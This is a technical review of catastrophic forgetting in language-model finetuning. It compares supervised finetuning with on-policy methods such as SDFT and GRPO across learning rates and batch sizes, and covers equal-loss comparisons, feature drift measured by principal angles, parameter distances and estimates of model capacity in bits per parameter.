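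On the chemistry questions, SFT raised that model's score from 32.1% to 66.2% but cut its average on six older benchmarks from 65.5% to 53.4%. SDFT reached 70.2% and kept the average at 64.5%. The results for tool use and medical questions were similar. With a 3-billion-parameter model, though, SDFT learned less than SFT, because a weak model is a poor teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that SDFT takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time.

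They tried learning rates of 5e-6, 1e-5 and 5e-5 with batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. For each method, they reported the run that scored best on validation questions for the new task, regardless of how much the model forgot.

### The same experiments with smaller steps

Joshi and colleagues repeated the tool-use experiment and four of Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding SFT runs at lower learning rates. The table shows the gain on the new task, then the change in average performance on older abilities, both in percentage points. The on-policy method is SDFT for tool use and GRPO for the other four experiments.

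| New task and model | SFT, high rate | SFT, lower rate | On-policy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-7B | +26.1, −10.7 | +25.1, −1.4 | +26.1, −0.6 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| IFEval, Llama-3.2-1B | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

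For tool use, going from a learning rate of 5e-5 with batches of 64 to 1e-5 with batches of 16 lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points and preserved 9.27 points of older ability. The test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. Shenfeld and colleagues' sweep included the lower rate and the smaller batch, so they may well have trained a model like this one and passed over it because they selected on the new task alone. The selection rule may not explain the whole difference, because Joshi and colleagues also tried it and, for reasons they don't know, still had trouble reproducing as much forgetting as the original paper reported.

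The MMLU result for Llama-3.1-8B is the most striking because the lower-rate run learned more than the high-rate run and forgot nothing on average. Learning the task therefore did not require the high-rate run's 33-point loss, which is hard to explain by a shortage of capacity.

The learning rate in the original experiment is uncertain. Chen and colleagues' paper gives 5e-6 for the larger models, but their released training script uses 5e-5. Joshi and colleagues used the script's rate and found nearly as much forgetting as the paper had reported, which suggests that the original experiment used it too. Joshi and colleagues ran GRPO at 5e-6, a tenth of that rate. If the original study did the same, it compared supervised finetuning and GRPO at different learning rates.

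GRPO still did better than SFT on both measures for MMLU with the 1-billion-parameter model, and with the larger model, it improved more on IFEval than lower-rate SFT did. Joshi and colleagues tuned the settings for SFT but ran GRPO at only one setting per experiment, so tuning GRPO might increase its lead.

Joshi and colleagues did not repeat the *RL's Razor* experiments, and their criticism of selection rules applies less well there because Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared the best trade-offs from a whole sweep, not one chosen run per method. The sweep for the language models used learning rates no lower than 1e-5, but it included settings at which Joshi and colleagues found little forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could reach high accuracy on the chemistry questions only with substantial forgetting. Joshi and colleagues trained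 a model of that size on the same type of questions, and it gained 34.6 points while losing an average of 1.4 points. Neither paper explains the disagreement.

### Batch size and training time

The lower-rate runs in the table also used smaller batches, so they took more steps. On MMLU, the lower-rate run for Llama-3.1-8B took eight times as many steps at a fifth of the rate, which made the cap on its parameter movement 1.6 times as high. For tool use, the cap was 0.8 times as high. The parameters in the runs that forgot little could therefore move about as far as those in the runs that forgot a lot, and Joshi and colleagues found no noticeable difference in how far they did move. Forgetting seems to depend more on the size of the individual steps than on their total.

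Joshi and colleagues also varied the batch size at each learning rate. At rates too low to cause severe forgetting, batches of 16 generally matched or beat larger ones on the new task, with no extra forgetting. At higher rates, the effect of batch size depended on the task and the method. So the small batches probably helped the models learn at a low rate, and the low rate prevented most of the forgetting.

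Longer training could in principle have the same effect as smaller batches. On the chemistry questions, a third epoch at a low learning rate brought a modest gain but didn't match two epochs at a higher rate. This is a weak test, since a third epoch adds only 50% more steps, whereas Lin and colleagues trained for 20 epochs at 1e-6. Stopping the high-rate runs early would not have prevented severe forgetting, because it began early in training.

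### Choosing a run by gain and retention

For their main comparison of SFT and SDFT, Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks: the SDFT paper's chemistry task (Science), its tool-use task (ToolUse), and multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam. The nine prior-capability categories cover programming, instruction following, factual accuracy, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). Joshi and colleagues tried seven learning rates from 5e-6 to 1e-4 and three batch sizes, which gave 21 settings for SFT. SDFT had 42 because they also tried two values of $\alpha$. They repeated each setting with three random seeds.

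Their selection rule adds the gain on the new task to the change in prior capabilities and picks the setting with the highest sum. On Science, the SFT setting with the largest gain improved the score by 36.8 points and lost 8.5 points of prior capability, for a sum of 28.3. Another setting gained 34.6 and lost 1.4, for a sum of 33.2. The rule picks the latter, giving up 2.2 points on the new task to save 7.1 elsewhere. (These are the final test scores. The selection itself used separate validation questions, except on ToolUse, which had too few questions to split.)

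A developer might prefer to set a limit on forgetting and take the largest gain within it. The table shows both approaches, in percentage points:

| Task | Method | Gain at best sum | Forgetting at best sum | Gain, 2-point limit | Gain, 3-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Science | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| ToolUse | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
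| ToolUse | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 18.5 |

On Science and ToolUse, a well-chosen SFT run does about as well as SDFT, but on the bar exam it does clearly worse. With forgetting limited to two points, SFT gained at most 7.3 points on the bar exam. With a three-point limit, SFT still gained only 7.3 points, while SDFT gained 18.5. When SFT gained 23.3 points, it lost 9.9 points of prior capability.

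The bar exam is therefore the best evidence here that SFT sometimes can't teach a model something new without making it forget. But it also had the smallest training set, with 1,501 examples. Two epochs in batches of 16 came to only about 190 steps, compared with about 510 on ToolUse, so a model trained at a low rate had few steps in which to learn. Joshi and colleagues tested longer training only on Science, so it remains possible that ten epochs at a low rate would have taught the model more law without the forgetting.

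The averages also hide some large changes. After SFT on Science, instruction following fell from 73.3% to 64.2%, but programming rose by almost six points and offset much of the loss. After SFT on the bar exam, mathematics fell from 72.3% to 52.9%, refusal of harmful requests from 77.2% to 65.2%, and resistance to jailbreaks from 21.5% to 10.7%. A developer who cares about refusals would probably reject that run, even though it had the highest sum.

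Testing nine categories for each of 21 settings takes a lot of compute, so Joshi and colleagues devised a shorter search. It starts with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate, 3e-5. If the model forgets more than two points, the search moves to the lower rates, and otherwise to the higher ones. Each time, it tries the middle of the remaining rates. After three runs, it keeps the learning rate from the run with the best sum and tries it with the next batch size. If the result is no better, the search stops. On ToolUse, it went from 3e-5 to 1e-5 and then to 2e-5, the rate the full sweep also selected.

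The search took four runs instead of 21 and found the best setting on Science and ToolUse. On the bar exam, its choice was 2.72 points worse. The best sum there came at a learning rate of 5e-5, with almost ten points of forgetting, but the two-point rule had already directed the search towards lower rates. Testing only three categories (general knowledge, mathematics and refusals) led to the same choices as testing all nine, for both methods and all three tasks.

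### Learning several tasks in turn

Shenfeld and colleagues had also trained one model on three tasks in succession. With SFT, the model got worse at earlier tasks as it learned new ones, while with SDFT it retained them. Joshi and colleagues repeated this with Science followed by ToolUse, without the medical task because its data were unavailable. With a learning rate of 5e-5 in both stages, the SFT model reached 64.3% on ToolUse but forgot most of the chemistry it had learned. When they lowered the rate to 1e-5 and the batch size from 32 to 16 for the ToolUse stage only, the model learned ToolUse and kept its chemistry and general abilities about as well as with SDFT.

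They also trained a model with SFT on Science, ToolUse and the bar exam in turn, without severe forgetting. It's still unclear how to choose the settings when the later tasks aren't known in advance.

### What on-policy training still offers

SDFT is less sensitive than SFT to a badly chosen learning rate. As Joshi and colleagues raised the rate, forgetting grew from two points to 12 over a wider range of rates under SDFT than under SFT. Beyond that range, SDFT also did less damage, especially on ToolUse and the bar exam. The same was broadly true of a 14-billion-parameter model. This could matter to a developer who can't test old abilities thoroughly. But SDFT needs careful selection too. On the bar exam, choosing by new-task score alone gained 0.1 points and lost 3.1 points of prior capability. Joshi and colleagues estimate that SDFT takes 1.9 times as much computation to train as SFT,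 which offsets part of the saving on tuning.

Other tests of self-distillation came out shortly before this retest, so none of them is a reply to it. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) compares self-distillation at three learning rates with SFT at seven. Three are too few to show how wide self-distillation's safe range is. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tried SDFT on four Qwen and Llama models, and each model learned less on average than it did with SFT. After tool-use training, SDFT preserved more of the older abilities than SFT on three of the four. Llama-3.1-8B kept all of its older abilities on average with SDFT, but its score on tool use, the new task, fell from 52.6% to 35.1%.

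Zhu and colleagues also tested a version that keeps SDFT's teacher but trains on the example answers instead of the student's own. On all four models, it learned more than SFT on average, so a model can benefit from the teacher's probabilities without training on its own answers. After tool-use training, though, its retention was less than one point better than SFT's. Training on the student's own answers may therefore account for most of SDFT's better retention, or SDFT may have forgotten less partly because it learned less.

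Poorly tuned SFT can also make on-policy methods look better at learning the new task. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) revisited four published comparisons of SFT with on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's assessment of the student's answers. Tuning SFT separately raised its scores by 1.3 to 6.9 points.

The proposed link between KL divergence and forgetting has held up only partly. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 in their smaller models, and when they compared Self-SFT with ordinary SFT, a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that a model trained with RL kept more of its older abilities than one trained with SFT, even though it had diverged further from the base model. However,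 they measured divergence on the older tasks, whereas the claim in *RL's Razor* is about divergence on the new task. They also started RL from the SFT model.

The best-supported part of the on-policy explanation is that the choice of training answers affects forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. It attributes the difference to the answers being closer to what the Qwen model would have written anyway. A low learning rate doesn't change which answers a model is trained to produce, so a developer may need to consider both the learning rate and the data.

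## Comparisons at equal finetuning loss

A model finetuned at a low learning rate might forget less only because it has learned less. Comparing runs at equal finetuning loss can rule this out. Rofin et al. and Marek et al. both made this comparison and found that higher learning rates still caused more forgetting.

Research on low-rank adaptation (LoRA) shows that comparing methods at different finetuning losses can be misleading. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and it had a reputation for learning less and forgetting less than full finetuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports the same result when each method runs only at its best learning rate for the new task. Over a range of rates, however, full finetuning could also learn less and forget less, and there was always a fully finetuned checkpoint that learned more and forgot less than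 LoRA. LoRA can also learn less than full finetuning and still forget more, as it did when Marek and colleagues finetuned a model with 205 million parameters on mathematical text.

Comparing runs at the same finetuning loss avoids both problems. If two runs on the same network reach the same loss but one preserves more of the network's prior capabilities, the other run's extra forgetting was avoidable, regardless of the network's capacity.

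### Four models at every level of loss

Rofin and colleagues finetuned four models of about a billion parameters each: OLMo 1 and OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, Google's Gemma 3, and Hubble, which was built for studying memorisation. The data came from Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations in which people marked the better of two replies, and the models trained only on the preferred replies. At each learning rate, training continued until the model overfitted, defined as three checks, 500 steps apart, without improvement on held-out conversations, or until step 30,000.

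During each run, they tested checkpoints on six multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ contain science questions, PIQA and HellaSwag test common sense, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. They plotted each checkpoint's average score against its training loss, with one curve per run. In all four models, the curves for higher learning rates lay below those for lower ones, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of one target loss.

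Every finetuned model lost some general ability, even at the low learning rates. Part of that loss may come from the test format, because the base models received plain questions while the finetuned models received the same questions inside a chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. The template can't explain the gap between learning rates, because all the finetuned models had the same template.

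The experiment gave qualitatively similar results on Tülu 3, a broader collection of instructions and answers, but the curves were mostly flat. The models lost general ability quickly at the start, then lost little more as their training loss kept falling. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that new information pushes out old information, because forgetting should then have grown as the models learned more.

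Multiple-choice tests like these probably understate the damage. The tool-use experiment of Joshi and colleagues included two of the six, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, alongside tests that require the model to write an answer. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent, before and after SFT:

| Run | Tool use | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | HumanEval (programming) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
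| Base model | 41.2 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| 1e-5, batches of 16 | 66.3 | 61.1 | 71.8 | 61.2 | 69.9 |
| 5e-5, batches of 64 | 67.4 | 58.3 | 73.3 | 47.4 | 40.1 |

At the higher rate, the average score on HellaSwag and WinoGrande fell by only 0.7 points, while the instruction-following score fell by 33. A study that used only the first two tests would have found almost no forgetting. Rofin and colleagues found gaps on tests like these, but they did not test programming or instruction following, where the gaps could be larger.

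### Measuring feature drift

Rofin and colleagues also asked whether the learning rate changes how a model represents text internally. For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. The values of these numbers at a given layer are the model's activations at that layer. Across many tokens, the activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the directions of greatest variation roughly show which features the model uses.

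The measure of feature drift compares these main directions before and after finetuning. Let the rows of $Q_{\text{base}}$ be the $k$ main directions in the base model, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and let $Q_{\text{FT}}$ hold those of the finetuned model. The mean principal angle (MPA) is

$$\text{MPA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \arccos\left(\sigma_i\left(Q_{\text{base}}\, Q_{\text{FT}}^{\top}\right)\right)$$

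The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the product. Each is the cosine of the angle between a direction in the old set and its best match in the new one.

For example, suppose that there are two activations and $k = 1$, and that the base model's activations spread out mainly along the horizontal axis, so the main direction is $(1, 0)$. After finetuning, they spread out mainly along $(0.8, 0.6)$. Their dot product is $1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.6 = 0.8$, and the angle with a cosine of 0.8 is 0.64 radians, or about 37 degrees. If finetuning had only doubled every activation, the main direction would not have changed and the angle would be zero. The largest possible angle is $\pi/2$, about 1.57 radians, which occurs when the new direction is at right angles to the old one.

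In this example, the MPA would be zero for $k = 2$ whatever finetuning changed, because the two main directions would span the whole plane both before and after. The MPA only measures movement out of the space that the main directions span, not rearrangement within it.

On both datasets, higher learning rates produced larger angles at any given training loss. In OLMo 1, the angle rose steeply in the first steps, and it was already larger at higher learning rates, although the losses were still similar. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to the effect of individual steps, in which a higher learning rate increases the drift by more than it reduces the loss.

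Rofin and colleagues checked the measure on Gemma 3 with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given token. Researchers like this form because many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role. Rofin and colleagues used four of the sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind has published for Gemma 3, each from a different layer and with about 16,000 features. They measured how far the feature values moved during finetuning. This distance correlated almost perfectly with the MPA, and at equal loss it was again larger at higher learning rates.

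The check shows that the angles are not an artifact of one formula. It gives less support to the claim that drift destroys knowledge, because both measures record only how far the activations have moved from those of the base model. If finetuning rotated one layer's output and rotated the next layer's input weights to match, both measures would show drift, but the model's answers would stay the same. Drift and forgetting both increase with the learning rate, and Rofin and colleagues find it natural that a model preserves less when its features move more. To show that drift itself causes forgetting, an experiment would have to vary the drift while holding the learning rate fixed.

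### The cost of a lower rate

Marek and colleagues used far smaller models, with six million parameters, which made it practical to train at very low learning rates. They pretrained the models on English text until the loss reached 3.2 per token, at which point a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4%. They then finetuned the models on Spanish at various learning rates, stopped each run at the same Spanish loss, and measured how much English the model had forgotten.

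Lower learning rates during finetuning reduced forgetting, both with ordinary finetuning and with replay, which mixes in data similar to the pretraining data. But the benefit shrank as the rate fell, and eventually lowering it further didn't help. A higher learning rate during pretraining also reduced forgetting.

The levelling-off has a simple explanation. With small enough steps, training closely follows one particular curve through parameter space, the path it would take if the steps were infinitely small. Halving the learning rate then produces the same path in twice as many steps, and the run arrives at nearly the same model when it reaches the target loss. In this range, Marek and colleagues found that the learning rate $\eta$ multiplied by the number of steps $N$ was constant:

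$$\eta N \approx c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx \frac{c}{\eta}$$

If a run needs 500 steps at 1e-4, then $c$ is 0.05. Reaching the same loss takes about 5,000 steps at 1e-5 and 50,000 at 1e-6. Every step uses the same amount of computation at a fixed batch size, so a learning rate ten times lower requires about ten times as much computation.

Smaller batches can make up for some of this. On tool use, the lower-rate run took four times as many steps in the same two epochs, close to the five times that the rule requires. This wasn't possible on the bar exam, because the SFT run with the best combined score, at 5e-5, already used the smallest batches in the sweep. By the same rule, a run at 1e-5 would have needed ten epochs instead of two to learn as much. However, the rule comes from tiny models learning Spanish, and ten passes through a small dataset could cause a lot of memorisation.

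Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest learning rate that doesn't compromise performance on the new task. The Spanish experiment suggests that stopping at the learning rate where forgetting levels off would take less compute. That learning rate is unknown for models with billions of parameters, and it probably depends on the data.

A lack of capacity may not be the cause of forgetting that remains at very low learning rates. In the mathematics experiment with the 205-million-parameter model, ordinary finetuning still caused forgetting at a learning rate of 1e-5, and adding replay at the same rate reduced it.

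### Training loss and unseen questions

Even when runs are matched on training loss, the low-rate run makes more passes through the data and may have memorised more of the answers. One could then still object that the low-rate model forgot less because it had learned less that was useful.

Rofin and colleagues ended each run when its held-out loss stopped improving. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it, because two checkpoints with equal training loss can still have different held-out losses. Their appendix plots held-out loss separately for each learning rate, but they did not compare runs at equal held-out loss.

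The mismatch doesn't matter for the question of capacity. If the high-rate run had memorised more of the answers' exact wording, and this had displaced older knowledge, the loss of that knowledge would still have been avoidable, because the low-rate run reached the same training loss on the same network without it. If the low-rate run had memorised more, it would have had more to store, and it still forgot less.

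Held-out performance matters more to a developer, who wants to know whether the extra forgetting brings any benefit. In their retests, Joshi and colleagues scored the models on separate questions and often found very little benefit, though the bar exam was an exception.

### Parameter distance

Two runs with the same finetuning loss may also have moved different distances from the base model. Rofin and colleagues argue that the size of the parameter changes can't trivially explain their result, because all the runs reach the same loss and so travel equally far "with respect to the SFT objective". But equal distance in loss doesn't imply equal distance in parameters. A run with large steps could overshoot back and forth, or drift in directions that barely affect the finetuning loss, and end up much further from the base model.

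Joshi and colleagues measured the parameter distances directly, looking for a warning sign that a developer could watch during training without testing old abilities. They tracked three distances between the current and original parameters: the sum of the absolute changes ($\ell_1$), the straight-line distance ($\ell_2$) and the largest change to any one parameter ($\ell_\infty$). They measured each in absolute terms and relative to the size of the original parameters, and also tracked the loss on the new task. None of these measurements differed noticeably between the runs with catastrophic forgetting and those without it.

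The result for the loss makes this sweep a rough equal-loss comparison. The model is about seven times the size of those that Rofin and colleagues used, and the effect is in the same direction as the one they found.

The result for distance might seem to contradict the finding on drift, since runs that forgot more showed larger changes in one study and not in the other. But the MPA measures changes in activations, and parameter changes of equal size can affect activations very differently. Take a layer that copies two inputs into two activations. Suppose that the inputs vary independently, the first typically by 10 and the second by only 0.1, so that the main direction is $(1, 0)$. Now let finetuning raise one of the layer's zero weights to 0.1:

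- If the weight carries the first input into the second activation, the main direction turns by about 0.1 radians.
- If it carries the second input into the first activation, the main direction turns by about 0.00001 radians.

All three distances are the same in both cases, yet the drift differs by a factor of about 10,000. So the two findings are compatible, and high rates may do damage by moving the parameters in worse directions. That is a conjecture about these experiments, since Joshi and colleagues did not measure angles and Rofin and colleagues did not report parameter distances. Similarly, the principal angles between weight matrices computed in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) measure how finetuning has turned the weights, but not how much the activations have changed on real text.

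The best evidence that the direction of the parameter change matters comes from *MixSD* (2026), a paper on teaching models new facts. It compares about 40 finetuned checkpoints at each of three model sizes. The size of the parameter change hardly predicted forgetting, with correlations of 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10 for models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. A second measure predicted it better, with correlations of 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57. This measure gives more weight to parameters where a small change strongly affects the base model's predictions on general benchmarks. The checkpoints came from different training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

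Shenfeld and colleagues had found something similar in *RL's Razor*. In their small image-classifying network, large parameter changes sometimes caused no forgetting, while small ones sometimes caused forgetting. A distance weighted by sensitivity predicted forgetting better than the $\ell_1$ distance did. However, the spectral norm, which measures the most that a weight change can stretch any input, predicted it as well as the weighted distance without using sensitivity.

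Distance is sometimes informative. Kim and colleagues found that models tended to answer harmful requests more often the further their weights had moved. *RAFT* (2026) describes a finetuning method that retained more than ordinary SFT and also kept SmolLM3-3B closer to its original weights, at an average relative distance of 0.0458 against 0.0524. But RAFT also changes the training data and adds distillation, so either of these could explain its better retention, rather than the 13% shorter distance.

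These results don't give developers the warning sign that Joshi and colleagues were looking for. Calculating the sensitivity measure in *MixSD* requires examples of the old abilities. The KL divergence on the new task can be calculated without them, and it was the best predictor of forgetting in *RL's Razor*. But *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on Qwen and Llama models with seven and eight billion parameters and found mixed results. A larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on a dataset of biomedical questions. Each correlation was calculated from only six models, so it would have to reach about 0.8 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

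## Experiments on model capacity and on recovering lost abilities

The idea that models forget because they run out of capacity is most plausible for a small model that has learned from a huge amount of text. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than it could store. Experiments on very small models suggest that a network that is already full loses old information when it learns new information. But an ordinary finetuning dataset contains very little information compared with what a model with billions of parameters can store, and some abilities that seemed lost have come back after brief retraining.

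### How many bits a parameter can store

Researchers estimate a network's capacity by training it on data whose information content they know exactly, and adding more data until the network can't store any more. They measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used invented biographies in *Physics of Language Models*. A program chose each person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random and put them into English sentences. None of these facts follows from the others, so a model has to store each one. There are about 210 trillion combinations, or 47.6 bits per person, plus a few bits for the name.

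Because a model may learn the facts imperfectly, the estimate subtracts what it still gets wrong. For $N$ people and a network with $P$ parameters, the number of bits per parameter is

$$R = \frac{N \log_2 \dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N \log_2 \dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million), $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of facts, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's average losses on a person's name and facts. If the model predicts every fact perfectly, $p_2$ is zero and the second term is the full 47.6 bits per person. If it does no better than random guessing, $e^{p_2}$ equals $S_0$ and the second term is zero.

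Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters. Networks trained on each fact 1,000 times stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Those trained on each fact 100 times stored at most about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 100 million parameters could hold the details of about 3.8 million people.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used sequences of random tokens instead. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 options carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. For $N$ sequences $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the amount the model has memorised is

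$$M = 704\,N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(-\log_2 p_\theta(x_i)\right)$$

The sum is the number of bits someone with the model would still need to write the sequences down. An untrained model that gives every token a probability of 1/2,048 leaves all 704 bits per sequence, so it has memorised nothing. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.5 leaves 64 bits per sequence, so it has memorised the other 640.

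As the dataset grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off. A network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 sequences. Networks of different shapes averaged 3.5 bits per parameter when trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers. Morris and colleagues estimate about 3.6 overall. They consider this a lower bound, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

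The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A network trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences, and Allen-Zhu and Li don't count that as knowledge. Estimates also depend on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found only about 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, as do Marek and colleagues.

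A network filled during pretraining can still learn more. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, pretrained a network with 2.2 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and then finetuned all its parameters on random sequences. It stored 3.95 bits per parameter, about as much as Morris and colleagues found in networks trained from scratch. The random tokens presumably displaced much of what the network had learned from Wikipedia.

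### Small models with no room left

Marek and colleagues tested the capacity explanation directly. They trained a network with 6 million parameters on English and Spanish text, mixed in different proportions, until the loss stopped improving. No mixture gave a low loss on both languages. This experiment is the closest anyone has come to measuring $F(\ell)$, the lowest loss on old text that a network can combine with a given loss on new text. The true $F$ could still be lower, because training might have missed better solutions.

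They then finetuned two pretrained networks of this size on Spanish. One had been pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, or about 100 billion tokens in total. To limit forgetting, they penalised divergence from the base model's predictions on text the base model had generated. The first network improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English. With a stronger penalty, the second network kept more English but learned less Spanish.

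The second network had more English to lose, so Marek and colleagues also compared networks of different sizes that had all reached the same loss in pretraining. They finetuned each one at many penalty strengths until it reached a target loss on Spanish or had made 100 passes through the data. With a weak penalty, every network reached the target but forgot a lot. A strong penalty reduced forgetting but kept the smallest networks from reaching the target. The same thing happened to networks of a fixed size after long pretraining.

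A network with no spare capacity should fail in these ways, but a shortage of capacity may not be the only cause. The penalty requires the finetuned model to reproduce the base model's predictions, including its mistakes. A network could have room for good English and good Spanish, but not for good Spanish and an exact copy of its earlier English. The small networks also needed more pretraining to reach the same loss as the large ones, and research on catastrophic overtraining suggests that long pretraining may make a network easier to damage for reasons other than a lack of capacity.

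Marek and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. Most of their experiments used networks with at most 46 million parameters. They also inferred how full each network was from its size and pretraining loss, without measuring how much information it held.

Marek and colleagues finetuned small networks of different sizes on mathematical text. Larger networks forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. But even at these small sizes, adding the penalty on old text reduced forgetting far more than using a larger network did.

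### How much a finetuning dataset adds

By a rough calculation, the same finetuning data would take up a much smaller share of a larger model's capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Suppose that the finetuning data consist of 10,000 answers of 300 tokens each, and that each token adds one bit. The dataset then carries 3 million bits, which is about 0.01% of the model's capacity, compared with about 14% for a network with 6 million parameters.

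Assuming one bit per token is reasonable for a model that can already predict much of the text. A token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, which equals one bit. If that is the model's average loss per token before finetuning, one bit per token is enough to memorise every answer word for word. Even at 11 bits per token, as with the random tokens of Morris and colleagues, the dataset would take up only 0.1% of the model's capacity.

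In practice, a model may store much less about its training examples. Tan and colleagues used LoRA to finetune a model on 2,000 sums with three-digit numbers, and its accuracy on new sums rose from 77% to about 95%. To measure what it had stored about the training sums themselves, they compared how well it predicted their answers with how well it predicted the answers to unseen sums. The difference was only about 193 bits in total, or a tenth of a bit per sum, which doesn't include what the model learned about addition in general. But when they hid random two-digit codes in another dataset, the model stored 92% of the information in the codes. The amount a model stores therefore depends on whether the answers contain information it couldn't have worked out.

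The model's capacity is about 29 gigabits, but pretraining may already have filled it. If each of Llama 3's 15 trillion pretraining tokens had left a hundredth of a bit in the network, the total would be 150 gigabits, about five times that capacity. Even if the model has no room left, as the strongest version of the capacity explanation holds, 3 megabits of new information need to displace only about 3 megabits of old information, or one part in 9,600. For such a small replacement to lower a model's scores on its old tests by 30 points, the displaced information would have to be exceptionally important.

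A network can lose skills during finetuning even when it has free space, because a bit count doesn't show how the network stores those skills. The capacity experiments used separate facts or random sequences, where losing one item does little harm to the others. The tendency to follow instructions, however, may take up very little space and still affect every answer. Training also has no rule for overwriting the least valuable information first. And a network may not be able to use its free space quickly, since Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored half as much when trained on each fact 100 times instead of 1,000.

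LoRA also lets us test whether the space matters, because it adds parameters to the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA learns as well as full finetuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, so the added parameters have enough room for what the model learns. The smallest adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. At the 2 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured in similar adapters on smaller models, it could hold 6 megabits, twice as much as the dataset in the example. Yet models finetuned with LoRA also forget, even though their original weights don't change and removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. So a model can forget, by the usual measures, without overwriting anything.

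### What equal loss implies about capacity

Comparisons at equal finetuning loss avoid the need to estimate how full a network is. Suppose that a base model has a loss of 2.00 on old text. Two finetuning runs reach the same loss $\ell$ on the new task, after which the high-rate run has a loss of 2.30 on old text and the low-rate run has a loss of 2.05. The low-rate run proves that this network can combine $\ell$ on the new task with 2.05 on old text, so

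$$F(\ell) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{low}}) = 2.05$$

Capacity can therefore account for at most 0.05 of the high-rate run's increase of 0.30, and a better run might reduce even that.

The same argument applies to accuracy on old tasks, which Rofin and colleagues measured. A lack of capacity can explain at most the accuracy lost in their best runs, not the difference in accuracy between high and low learning rates.

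One objection is that a high learning rate might increase forgetting by making poorer use of the network's space, which would reduce its capacity. Morris and colleagues define capacity as the most information that a given training procedure can put into a network. The learning rate is part of the procedure, so two runs on one network can have different capacities. Tan and colleagues found an example when they added adapters to the attention layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The adapters stored 0.53 bits per parameter at a learning rate of 1e-3 and nothing at 3e-3. But if a high rate increases forgetting in this way, a lower rate would solve the problem without a larger network, so this is still an optimisation explanation.

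Capacity and learning rate may also interact, which is a more serious complication. A network with spare capacity probably has many solutions that preserve old abilities, and even large steps may lead to one of them. A nearly full network may have very few, and small steps are more likely than large ones to reach them. The difference in forgetting between two learning rates would then be larger in a fuller network. Comparing learning rates at equal loss on a single network can't show whether the difference would be as large in one with more spare capacity.

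### A model twice the size

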